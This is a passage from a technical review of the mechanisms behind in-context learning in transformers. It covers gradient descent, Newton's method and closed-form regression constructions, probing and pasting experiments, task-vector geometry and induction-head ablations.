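For chains with one parent, the ablations by Gibson and colleagues provide evidence from intervention that trained models contain such a copier.

### Interventions in the regression models

The regression models lack a comparable test. The closest Guo and colleagues come is their pasting experiment. They took layers 5 to 12 of a model with a three-layer Φ, froze them, and fed them ordinary linear regression problems through a small trainable embedding. One version of the embedding gave each label token only its label. Another also gave it the input, so the copying was already done. Both gave reasonable but not optimal predictions, and the second did slightly better.

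The first version did not fail, even though its upper layers received no ready-made pairs. Those layers probably still included the one that copies, because the researchers cut the model after layer 4, and in their probes the representation reached the label tokens at layer 5 or 6. That would explain why supplying the copy in advance made so little difference.

A more direct test would block the attention from each label token to its input, one layer at a time, and measure how much the regression error rises. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies this type of test to small transformers that have to match closing brackets with opening ones. It blocks single attention connections and also patches activations at the position of the closing bracket. Patching before the attention step of layer 1 restored essentially none of the correct answers,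 and patching at or after that step restored all of them. This locates the retrieval in a single attention step, which is more precise than the probes on regression models can be.

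## How the upper layers carry out the learning step

Once each label token holds Φ(xⱼ) next to yⱼ, the remaining task is ordinary ridge regression on these pairs. The construction of Guo and colleagues minimises an averaged form of the ridge objective,

J(w) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (w · Φ(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where n is the number of demonstrations before the query. (The averaging changes the scale of λ.) An exact formula for the best w exists, but it requires inverting a matrix, whereas attention mostly multiplies and adds. Gradient descent needs only multiplication and addition. It starts from w = 0 and repeats

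w ← w − η [(1/n) Σⱼ (w · Φ(xⱼ) − yⱼ) Φ(xⱼ) + λw],

where the bracket is the gradient of J and η is the step size.

In the squaring example, the demonstrations have the features 1 and 4 and the labels 2 and 8, and the query has the feature 9. With λ = 0 and η = 0.1, gradient descent proceeds as follows:

| Step | Errors on the demonstrations before the step | Weight after the step | Prediction for the query |
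|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 and −8 | 1.7 | 15.3 |
| 2 | −0.3 and −1.2 | 1.955 | 17.6 |
| 3 | −0.045 and −0.18 | 1.993 | 17.9 |

The correct weight is 2 and the correct prediction is 18. Each step removes 85% of the remaining error.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Guo and colleagues show how a single attention layer can take such a step. The input token of the query stores the current guess w. After the copying step, each Φ(xⱼ) appears at two earlier positions, its own input token and the label token that follows, so the construction splits the prediction w · Φ(xⱼ) equally between them. The attention query contains w/2 and −1, and the key at a label token contains Φ(xⱼ) and yⱼ, so the score there is w · Φ(xⱼ)/2 − yⱼ. At the input token, the key has a zero in place of the label, so the score is w · Φ(xⱼ)/2.

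In step 2 of the example, where w = 1.7, the first demonstration gets the scores 0.85 − 2 = −1.15 and 0.85, which add up to −0.3, the error in the table. Both positions have the value −ηΦ(xⱼ), so the head sums error times feature over all the demonstrations and moves w in the opposite direction.

The construction needs two more heads. Its attention function sets negative scores to zero, but errors are often negative, so the first head adds a large constant to every score and the second subtracts the effect of that constant. The third supplies the ridge term, −ηλw. The layer does this at every input token at once, and each input token has its own w, fitted only to the demonstrations before it. After the last step, a final attention layer multiplies w by the query's features.

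### How many layers this takes

Part (b) of Theorem 1 bounds the number of layers needed for this stage. To bring every prediction within ε of the ridge prediction, a number of layers of order κ log(1/ε) is enough, with

κ = 1 + B²/λ,

where B is the largest allowed length of Φ(x). The logarithm means that each additional decimal place costs the same number of layers. The factor κ compares the steepest and the flattest directions in which J can curve. The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest direction determines how long gradient descent takes with steps of that size.

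The proof also gives an explicit formula for the number of layers, and the result is large for realistic values. Suppose the features have length one, as in the experiments, the coefficient vectors have length up to 5, and the tolerance is 0.1. With λ = 0.25, κ is 5 and the formula gives 61 layers. With λ = 0.01, κ is 101 and the formula gives 1,188. The trained models had 12 layers in total.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts only the curvature that λ provides and ignores the curvature from the data. In the worked example λ is zero, so κ would be infinite, but three steps are enough. A gap this large may also mean that trained models use something faster than plain gradient descent.

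### Gradient descent and its rivals

Theorists have largely settled how a single layer of linear attention carries out the learning step. As *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) recounts, the weights that minimise the training objective carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix rescales the gradient. An idealised form of training reaches these weights from a suitable starting point.

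When von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper models, with several attention layers, the models improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature, which amounts to taking longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in steep directions. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* constructs two solvers. One takes gradient steps and needs a width proportional to d, the number of input entries. The other uses the Sherman–Morrison formula to update a matrix inverse each time it adds a demonstration, and needs a width proportional to d².

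The same study compared a trained 16-layer model with several textbook methods on noiseless problems with eight input entries. With fewer than eight demonstrations, many linear rules fit the data perfectly, so different methods can give different answers. The model agreed closely with least squares, and much less with a single gradient step or a single pass that updates on one demonstration at a time. But this rules out only short runs of gradient descent, since a long run starting from zero weights ends at the least-squares solution.

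In the late layers, probes of the activations recovered the coefficient vector and the moment matrices, which are sums of products of the data's entries. Both were encoded only nonlinearly, and the study calls the evidence preliminary. A nonlinear probe may do part of the calculation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has computed the quantity. *Task Vector Geometry* (2026) likewise finds that predictions can be read from the layers but fitted weights cannot. Even if a probe recovered the coefficients clearly, that would not show which algorithm produced them.

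### Faster convergence than gradient descent

The number of layers a model needs to reach a given accuracy is more informative. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted a new output stage to each layer of a trained model to get a prediction from each one. They then compared these predictions with the successive steps of known algorithms.

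The closest match was iterative Newton's method. This method approximates the inverse of S = Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ by a matrix M, which it improves by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM,

and it obtains the coefficients as w = M Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ. In the squaring example, S = 1² + 4² = 17 and the sum of label times feature is 34. Starting from M = 0.05, the successive weights are 1.7, 1.955, 1.99899 and 1.9999995. Gradient descent reaches the same four values after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Each Newton iteration thus does as much as all the gradient steps before it put together.

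This difference becomes large on ill-conditioned problems, where the error curves much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the step size is 1. Gradient descent removes the error in the steep direction in one step but only 1% of the remaining error in the flat direction per step, so it needs 459 steps to reduce the flat direction's error to a hundredth of its starting value. Newton's method needs nine iterations from the same starting point.

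Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer of their transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent would have needed hundreds of steps to match some individual layers. The error fell at an accelerating rate from layer 3 to layer 8 and more slowly after that, perhaps because it was already so small that reducing it further would have barely lowered the training loss. A 24-layer model showed the same acceleration, and ill-conditioned data did not slow the transformers much.

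These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out one Newton iteration per layer, with a few extra layers before and after, but this construction doesn't explain how a trained layer achieves three iterations. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent converges as fast as Newton's method. The comparison covers predictions and the coefficients they imply, so it doesn't show that the activations contain the matrix M. Whether language models do anything like gradient descent is a separate dispute.

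### Solving the equation directly

A model might instead compute the exact formula, including the division. Most transformers contain a component that can divide, called layer normalisation. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. Hagiwara (2026) uses this in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* to build a two-layer transformer for regression with one input and an intercept.

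The least-squares prediction for a query u is then

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. In the squaring example, with the features as inputs, x̄ = 2.5, ȳ = 5, V = 2.25 and C = 4.5. The prediction for the feature 9 is 5 + 2 × 6.5 = 18.

The first layer of the construction subtracts the averages. The second layer writes four numbers into a vector: V, −V, and a very small multiple of C(u − x̄) and its negative. The last two are so small that the vector's standard deviation is almost exactly proportional to V. Layer normalisation therefore divides C(u − x̄) by V, and the output stage scales the result back up.

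Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, refined the construction by excluding the query from the averages, then trained ten models of this kind. If a model used this method, the standard deviation inside its second normalisation step should track V from prompt to prompt. Their reciprocals had a correlation above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs, one of which was the most accurate, with an error of 0.000058. Gradient descent needed four steps with a well-chosen step size to do about as well (0.000061), and a single step left an error of 0.043.

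Two of the other runs had errors of 0.000090 and 0.000095, although their correlations were only 0.46 and 0.35. In ten runs of the earlier version, the most accurate model had a correlation of 0.51. Models with the same architecture and training procedure therefore seem to reach good solutions in different ways, and a mechanism found in one run may be absent from another.

The setting also favoured a direct solution. The models had only two layers, which limits how often they can repeat a step, and they were trained on least-squares predictions instead of noisy labels. A penalty on the output weights encouraged compact solutions. The evidence is limited to correlations and fitted formulas, since Hagiwara did not intervene on the normalisation step to test whether the predictions depended on it.

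### The pasting experiment

The studies above try to identify the algorithm. Guo and colleagues used their pasting experiment to test something more basic, whether the upper layers can learn from demonstrations without the lower layers. The upper layers have only ever received activations from the layers below, so they can't take raw numbers directly. The researchers therefore placed a small trainable embedding between the numbers and the upper layers.

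As described earlier, they froze layers 5 to 12 of a model with a three-layer Φ, here with a noise level of 0.1, and tested them on ordinary linear regression. They cut the model at this point because the probes had suggested that it computes Φ by layer 4. The original output stage also stayed frozen, so training adjusted only the embedding. Besides the two linear embeddings already mentioned, the researchers tried a complete transformer layer:

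| Embedding | What it supplies at a label token | Result with frozen layers 5 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The label | Reasonable, but not optimal |
| Linear with copying | The label and its input | Slightly better, still not optimal |
| One transformer layer | A vector that can draw on all earlier positions | Nearly optimal |

The results were much the same for a model trained with a noise level of 0.5.

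The embedding may learn part of the solution, especially when it is a transformer layer, which gave the best result and can combine information from different demonstrations. Guo and colleagues argue that the upper layers must do most of the learning, because a one-layer transformer achieves nothing by itself (its error was 1.01). This comparison is not decisive, because a layer on its own has to pair inputs with labels as well as learn from them. With eight more layers above it, the same layer could do useful preparation, such as the pairing, and leave more of the upper layers' capacity for fitting.

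The linear embeddings are stronger evidence against the objection. They apply one matrix, with 256 × 21 = 5,376 entries, separately at each position, so they can't combine demonstrations. Any learning from the prompt must happen in the frozen layers, and the predictions were still reasonable. The remaining gap suggests that the upper layers work best on activations in a particular form, which a single matrix can only approximate.

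Guo and colleagues also found no difference between starting the transformer embedding from random weights and starting it from the model's original layer 4. The near-optimal result therefore doesn't depend on what layer 4 had already learned.

Guo and colleagues do not report a control with eight layers frozen at random weights and the same embeddings trained below them. This control would be useful because random attention layers also mix information between positions, and a trained embedding might be able to exploit this. If the error stayed high, it would confirm that the upper layers' ability comes from training and not simply from their architecture.

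The experiment also does not show which algorithm the upper layers use, because gradient descent, Newton's method and a direct solution would all solve the pasted problems.

### Failures outside the training distribution

Least squares works for numbers of any size. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested whether the same is true of transformers trained on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b. They studied more than 30 models with up to 18 layers, each trained on over a billion examples. For the models in the next table, a, b and x all came from a standard normal distribution during training. The researchers then drew a and b from wider distributions and left the distribution of x unchanged. The figures are average squared errors:

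| Standard deviation of a and b | 12-layer transformer | Average of the three nearest demonstrations | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

The data had no noise, so least squares would make no error in any row. On familiar problems the transformer was more accurate than averaging the labels of the nearest inputs, but on the widest distribution its error was 18 times as large. An 18-layer model did only slightly better there, with an error of 64.6.

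Naim and colleagues traced much of this to what they call boundary values, limits that a model's predictions do not exceed. They are easiest to see in models trained with a, b and x between −5 and 5, where no label can be larger than 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When the researchers tested such a model on f(x) = 9x, it followed the line fairly well as long as 9x was between −30 and 30. Beyond that, its predictions stayed near 30 or −30, and further out they became erratic.

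From this they conclude that the models do not perform linear regression. They suggest that a model instead interpolates between stored sequences that resemble the prompt, but they have not shown this mechanism inside a model. They acknowledge that their own results make simple memorisation unlikely. The training data were far too extensive to store, and the model could handle a slope of 9, which never occurred in training, as long as the labels stayed in the usual range.

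Whether such a failure counts against a particular algorithm depends on what changes in the prompt. Suppose both features in the squaring example are three times as large, 3 and 12, and the labels are 6 and 24. The correct weight is still 2, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 now jumps from 0 to 15.3 and then to −86.4, because that step size is too large for the new features. The transformer of Garg and colleagues also became inaccurate when they tripled the inputs. Gradient descent with a fixed step size could fail in the same way, so this result doesn't rule it out.

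If the labels in the example are 20 and 80 instead of 2 and 8, every weight in the first table becomes ten times as large, and so does every prediction. The same is true of Newton's method and the exact formula. None of these procedures has a maximum output, so a model with boundary values can't be carrying out any of them exactly from start to finish.

The limit could still arise after the learning step. These small models follow the GPT-2 design, which applies layer normalisation to the last activation before reading out the prediction. This limits the size of the vector, and therefore of the prediction, even if earlier layers have computed the right coefficients. Naim and colleagues propose instead that the model memorises the largest and smallest values in its training data. Researchers could compare these explanations by probing the upper layers for the coefficients on prompts whose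 labels exceed the limit.

Training on a wider range raises the boundary values. Models trained with a standard deviation of 10 handled large numbers better than models trained with a standard deviation of 1 but were less accurate on small ones, a trade-off that textbook least squares does not have.

It is therefore reasonable to say that these transformers approximate least squares over the range of their training data. Calling the computation "least squares" or "Newton's method" without naming that range would wrongly imply that they also succeed outside it. The same limit applies to the pasting experiment, whose test problems came from the distribution used to train the embedding. Its near-optimal result doesn't show how the upper layers would handle much larger inputs or labels.

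## How a model selects among several representations

In the regression experiments by Guo and colleagues described so far, the representation function Φ stayed fixed while the coefficients w changed with every sequence. They also trained transformers on a mixture of three or six representation functions, each a different three-layer MLP with 20 outputs. For every sequence, they picked one function at random, drew new coefficients and used both to generate all the labels. The functions stay the same throughout training, so the weights can store them, but the model has to infer from the prompt which function applies and what w is.

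Suppose the candidates are Φ₁(x) = x² and Φ₂(x) = x, and the demonstrations are again (1, 2) and (2, 8). After the first demonstration, both functions suggest w = 2. For the second input, Φ₁ then predicts 2 × 4 = 8 and Φ₂ predicts 2 × 2 = 4, so the label 8 settles the matter. With noisy labels, the right function can also miss by chance. The best predictor therefore hedges by averaging the K ridge predictions:

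ŷ = Σⱼ ηⱼŷⱼ.

Here ŷⱼ is the ridge prediction based on Φⱼ, and the weight ηⱼ is the probability that the sequence uses Φⱼ, given the demonstrations.

### Deriving the weights

All functions are equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule ηⱼ is proportional to the probability of the observed labels under Φⱼ. This probability is a product with one factor per demonstration, the probability of the label yₖ given the demonstrations before it. Under Φⱼ, yₖ has a normal distribution around ŷⱼₖ, the ridge prediction made before yₖ was available. Its variance vⱼₖ is the noise variance σ² plus a term for the remaining uncertainty about w. The exact weights are therefore

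ηⱼ ∝ Πₖ exp(−(yₖ − ŷⱼₖ)² / 2vⱼₖ) / √vⱼₖ.

Once the demonstrations have pinned down w, vⱼₖ is close to σ², and the weights become a softmax of the summed squared errors:

ηⱼ ≈ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ/2σ²), where Eⱼ = Σₖ (yₖ − ŷⱼₖ)².

The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since without it the worst-fitting function would get the most weight. It also leaves out the factor ½ and extends the sum to the label the model has yet to predict.

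Suppose the errors of one function add up to 0.8 more than those of another. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, the weight of the function with the larger errors is exp(−1.6) ≈ 0.20 times the other's, so the weights are about 0.17 and 0.83. At σ = 0.1, the ratio is exp(−40), and the function with the smaller errors is practically certain. Odds of 99 to 1 require a gap of about 0.09 at σ = 0.1 and 2.3 at σ = 0.5.

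The approximation is overconfident early in a sequence. If σ = 0.1, Φ(x) has length one, and the coefficients have variance one, then vⱼₖ is 1.01 before the first demonstration, about a hundred times σ². It falls as the demonstrations narrow down w, but it stays well above σ² for much of the prompt because there are 20 coefficients to learn and only 41 pairs per sequence.

### What the probes found

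The trained models came close to the error of the best predictor, though not as close as the models with a single Φ. Ridge regression given the right function in advance did better than both, and this gap grew slightly with more functions or more noise.

A model can have low error without averaging the predictions. If the weights are 0.83 and 0.17 and the two predictions are 1 and 2, the average is 1.17. A model that picked the likelier function would predict 1, and its expected squared error would be only 0.03 higher, which is small compared with the noise variance of 0.25.

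Guo and colleagues probed the models trained on three functions. At σ = 0.1, the probe errors for all three representations fell at about the same rate through the lower layers and, at the input tokens, were lowest at layer 3. As in the single-representation models, the representations became readable at the label tokens in later layers. The ridge predictions began to emerge at layer 4, and the weights ηⱼ abruptly became readable at layer 10.

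The models for the two noise levels differed mainly in what remained in the upper layers:

| Probe target | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Representations in the upper layers | The one in use stays the most readable, and the others fade to the level of the raw input | No clear difference between them |
| Ridge predictions in the last layer | Mainly the one for the function in use | All three |

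The model thus seems to prepare the inputs in three ways and to start learning from each version before it selects one. But it may identify the right function before layer 10. The weights are a softmax of the summed errors Eⱼ, and at low noise each weight is close to 0 or 1. A linear probe for the weights would therefore fail on an activation that contained only the errors, even though they determine the answer. Probes for Eⱼ could show whether the model has them before layer 10.

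From these results, Guo and colleagues conjecture that at low noise the model selects while it learns and stops working on functions that are unlikely to do well, while at high noise it finishes learning with every function and then selects the best prediction. They did not test either conjecture with an intervention, and say that both need further work. One test would be to replace the activations at layer 10 with those from a sequence that uses another function. If these activations control the selection, the output should move towards the other function's prediction.

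### Choosing between algorithms

The idea of selecting after learning comes from *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which constructs transformers that choose between learning algorithms. In its first construction, called post-ICL validation (ICL is in-context learning), the model holds out some demonstrations, runs K algorithms on the rest, and measures each algorithm's error on the held-out ones. It then outputs a combination of the predictors whose error is lowest or close to it. Given the K predictions, three layers are enough to score the algorithms and choose among them.

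Bai and colleagues apply this to linear regression with an unknown noise level σ. In their experiments, the inputs have 20 entries and the coefficients have variance 1/20, so the right ridge penalty is λ = 20σ², which is 0.2 at σ = 0.1 and 5 at σ = 0.5. No single penalty suits both noise levels. They prove that with N demonstrations and K noise levels, the construction's error exceeds the optimum by at most a multiple of (log K / N)^(1/3). Halving this bound takes eight times as many demonstrations.

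The Bayes weights don't require setting demonstrations aside, because each label is used first to test the prediction made before it and then as training data. This suits a decoder, which already makes a prediction at every input token, but the model still has to bring each prediction together with the label at the next position.

In the second construction, pre-ICL testing, the model selects an algorithm before running any. For example, one attention layer with six heads can check whether all labels are 0 or 1. If they are, the later layers run logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no labels; otherwise, they run least squares. A check of the labels alone would not help with the mixture of representations. When Φ(x) always has length one, each label has the same distribution under every function, so the model has to use the relationship between labels and inputs.

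Bai and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers on such mixtures. One model, trained on both noise levels, nearly matched ridge regression with the right penalty for each level, at every position in the sequence. Models trained on only one noise level did worse on the other. Another model nearly matched least squares on regression problems and logistic regression on classification problems. These experiments show that one model can adapt its predictions to the type of problem, but they don't show how, because a model that computed the Bayes average directly would be at least as accurate as one that used validation. Bai and colleagues leave the internal workings as an open question.

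*In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) found that transformers could choose among candidates listed in the prompt, even when those candidates were absent from training. The candidates therefore need not be stored in the weights.

### Retrieving a known task or inferring a new one

In the mixture of representations, the model has to retrieve Φ from a short list but infer w from a continuous range. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) study when a model retrieves a whole task and when it infers one, and where in its activations it does each. They trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence: rolls of biased dice, linear regression with six coefficients, and Markov chains with six states. Each die, coefficient vector or transition table is a task.

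A dice example shows how the two modes differ. Suppose the training set contains only two dice, which land on six with probability 0.1 and 0.2, and a new die lands on six four times in ten rolls. A model that retrieves can only take a weighted average of the two known dice's probabilities, so it never predicts a six with probability above 0.2. A model that infers the task from scratch, treating all possible dice as equally likely before the rolls, predicts a six with probability (4 + 1)/(10 + 6) ≈ 0.31. For regression, inference from scratch is ridge regression.

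Yan and colleagues first trained models on three tasks. They defined each task's vector as the average activation late in that task's sequences, minus the average over all tasks. For most layers and positions, the activation was close to the sum of an overall average, a vector for the current token and a weighted mixture of the task vectors. The mixture started near the centre of the triangle formed by the three task vectors and moved towards the corner for the right task as the sequence grew.

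The mixture's coefficients closely followed the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. For regression, these probabilities are the softmax of −Eₖ/2σ², where Eₖ is the summed squared error of task k. The formula is exact here because each task has fixed coefficients w, so uncertainty about w adds nothing to the variance.

To test whether later layers use the mixture, the researchers replaced it with a random one and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The outputs moved towards the predictions for the new mixture. The average KL divergence from the target distribution (zero for identical distributions) fell from 0.23 to 0.06 in the Markov model and from 0.11 to 0.03 in the dice model. In the regression model, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1, which is still considerable when labels have a standard deviation of about 2.5.

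In one control on the Markov model, mixing the same three vectors with two of the labels swapped left a distance of 0.14, so it matters which task each vector represents, not just which plane the vectors span. In a second control, steering to the single most likely task left a distance of 0.09, more than steering to the full mixture did. The later layers of this model therefore average over tasks instead of selecting one. Nobody has reported the same test on the mixture of representations, where it could help decide whether the high-noise model selects one prediction, as Guo and colleagues conjecture, or averages all three.

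### What makes a model infer new tasks

Yan and colleagues then kept three major tasks for 90% of the training sequences and divided the other 10% among up to 1,024 minor tasks. With few minor tasks, the models retrieved tasks they had learned in training. With many, they came to infer tasks from scratch, so they could also handle tasks absent from training.

Adding minor tasks also leaves less training data for each one. To separate these effects, the researchers trained Markov models in which every minor task kept the same share of the data. These models still retrieved with 256 minor tasks, whereas the change came at about 150 when the minor tasks together made up the usual 10% of the data. Scarce data per task therefore drives the change. The point at which it happens also depends on the model's capacity, rising from about 32 minor tasks at width 32 to nearly 400 at width 512.

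In models with many minor tasks, activations for new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the plane of the major task vectors. By itself this is weak evidence, because two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Yan and colleagues therefore tested each part of the activation by intervening on the middle layers. They suppressed either the task-vector plane or a small set of perpendicular directions, which they had chosen by optimisation on minor tasks. The table gives the resulting increase in error as a percentage of what the model had gained from its context:

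| Model | Plane suppressed: major tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: major tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each intervention mostly damaged one ability and spared the other, while suppressing random perpendicular directions had an effect of only 2–3%. This is strong evidence that the two modes depend on different parts of the activation. But the intervention on the perpendicular directions reversed their contribution instead of just removing it, so it was stronger than an ordinary ablation. The separation also fails outside the middle layers. In the first five layers of the regression model, for example, suppressing the perpendicular directions severely damaged the major tasks as well.

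The account also holds only if the task and the last few tokens determine what comes next. It held for Markov chains in which the next state depends on up to ten earlier ones. It failed when the researchers hid balanced bracket strings among random tokens. Where a bracket had to match a distant one, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations.

### Similar patterns in pretrained language models

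Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models, using word tasks such as antonyms and translation into French. In every model except Gemma-3-4B, activations moved towards the right task vector as demonstrations accumulated, while activations for artificial tasks such as doubling a word stayed largely outside the space of the task vectors. The researchers did not intervene on these models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models.

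They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of statements by one of three personas, such as a psychopath or someone interested in science. The coefficient for the right persona rose from 0.33 with no statements to about 0.95 with 128. When they mixed statements from two personas, the coefficient rose almost linearly with the share from one of them. This result fits poorly with the researchers' reading of the coefficient as the model's belief about the persona.

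A Bayesian probability that a single persona wrote all the statements would change much more sharply. If each statement favours its own persona by two to one, then 24 statements from one persona and 8 from the other give odds of 2¹⁶ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1. The gradual rise looks more like an average over the statements.

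## Copying in language models: induction heads and their limits

In the regression models, copying only prepares the data. An attention head copies each input to its label, and later layers learn from the pair. In a language model, copying can also supply the answer. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the model can find the earlier "Mrs" and repeat what came after it. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads, and Gibson and colleagues found them in their Markov-chain models. Some researchers have proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in language models.

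### The induction circuit

Take the sequence A B C A. If the pattern repeats, the next token is B. The model makes this prediction at position 4, so it has to find position 2, but the token there is B, which doesn't resemble A. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and writes that token into the residual stream. Position 2 now holds B along with the information that A came before it.
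2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is position 2.
3. The head's values carry the token at each position itself. The head therefore copies B to position 4, where it raises the probability of B as the next token.

The first step is a fixed-distance copy, as in the construction of Guo and colleagues. It has to happen in a layer before the induction head, because position 2 must already contain A when the head computes its scores. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore can't form this circuit. The procedure doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works on random tokens that never occurred together in training.

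Researchers at Anthropic first described the circuit in 2021, in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for induction heads that works on models of any size. The test runs the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head is any head that attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely as the next output.

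### How strong the original evidence was

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. This is broader than learning from demonstrations. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

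In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was perhaps the first 1–2% of training. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little of the improvement.

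Individual predictions also changed in a way that looked like copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear together can still have a common cause. At this point in training, the models may have learned to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible but also many other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

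k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head below it. One-layer models now showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models the researchers also removed the induction heads directly. Without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score disappeared.

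The case for large models was much weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models, the new keys made less difference there, and they had only about 15 training snapshots for checking whether the two changes coincided. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. They also warned that new mechanisms can develop while the score stays constant. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so maintaining the same gap at the 500th probably becomes harder.

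### Copying more than the next token

An induction head in this strict sense copies one token at a time, so repeating a four-token word like "Colosseum" takes four steps. Olsson and colleagues already suspected that a looser version exists, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy whole lexical units. A head that copies a word's meaning could help produce a synonym or a translation, which literal copying can't do. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) also mentions heads that extract relations between words and heads that apply patterns to abstract variables.

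A model may also follow rules that have nothing to do with copying, even if copying is enough for most of its training data. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *In-Context Algebra*, using small transformers trained from scratch. Each sequence lists 200 facts of the form ab = c, which are products in finite groups (sets with a multiplication that obeys certain rules). The letters stand for different elements in every sequence, so the model can learn what they mean only from the other facts. The main model had four layers with eight heads each. Given enough facts, it was nearly always right, even on eight-element groups that were absent from training.

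Todd and colleagues considered five rules that could produce the answers. They wrote an ordinary program for each and applied the programs in the order below, each to the cases that the earlier ones had left unsolved. The shares are averages over sequences of different lengths:

| Rule | Example | Share of training data | Share when neither form of copying is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | ab = c, so ab = c | 67.9% | – |
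| Commutative copying | ab = c, so ba = c | 12.1% | – |
| Identity | dc = c, so dp = p | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | pp = q and pr = p, so pq = r | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | ab = c, bd = e and cd = f, so ae = f | 3.6% | 16.9% |

The identity rule works because dc = c shows that d is the element that leaves everything unchanged. The cancellation example assumes a group with only three elements, p, q and r. Multiplying p by different elements gives different results, and two of those results are already q and p, so the third must be r.

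These shares describe what the rules could solve, not whether the model uses them. The model was 92.4% accurate on the training data and 87.3% accurate on the cases without copying, slightly more than the five rules together can explain. On sequences of 50 facts, each built to test a single rule, it scored at least 97% for the first four rules but only 60% for associativity.

To find the mechanism, the researchers patched each attention head's output from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it was not. For verbatim copying, a single head in the last layer raised the probability of the target answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head was responsible for commutative copying, with an effect of 0.48. In some of the groups, ab and ba can differ, but the head still promoted the token it attended to more than 97% of the time, including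 when that token was wrong.

The copying head plays a different role in the identity rule. Another head in the last layer promotes both letters of the query, d and p in the table, and the copying head suppresses the one that earlier facts show to be the identity. When Todd and colleagues shifted the activations for an ordinary query towards those for identity queries, the model gave both letters nearly equal scores. When they also inserted a false fact that made one letter look like the identity, the model favoured the other letter.

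For cancellation, the researchers looked for 16 directions in the last layer's attention output that represent which letters belong to the same group. Replacing the part of the activation along these directions produced the expected answer in 99.8% of cases. This evidence is less direct than the result for the copying head, because they had trained the directions to produce that answer. They did not run interventions for associativity.

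Copying could solve 80% of the training data, but the model learned at least two rules for the rest. It learned these rules after it learned to copy, although parts of both had appeared earlier. Similarly, even if copying is useful for most of a language model's predictions, we can't conclude that the model relies on it for the rest.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, ablated induction heads in four open models (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, then removed them starting with the highest-ranked. For comparison, they removed random heads from outside the top 300.

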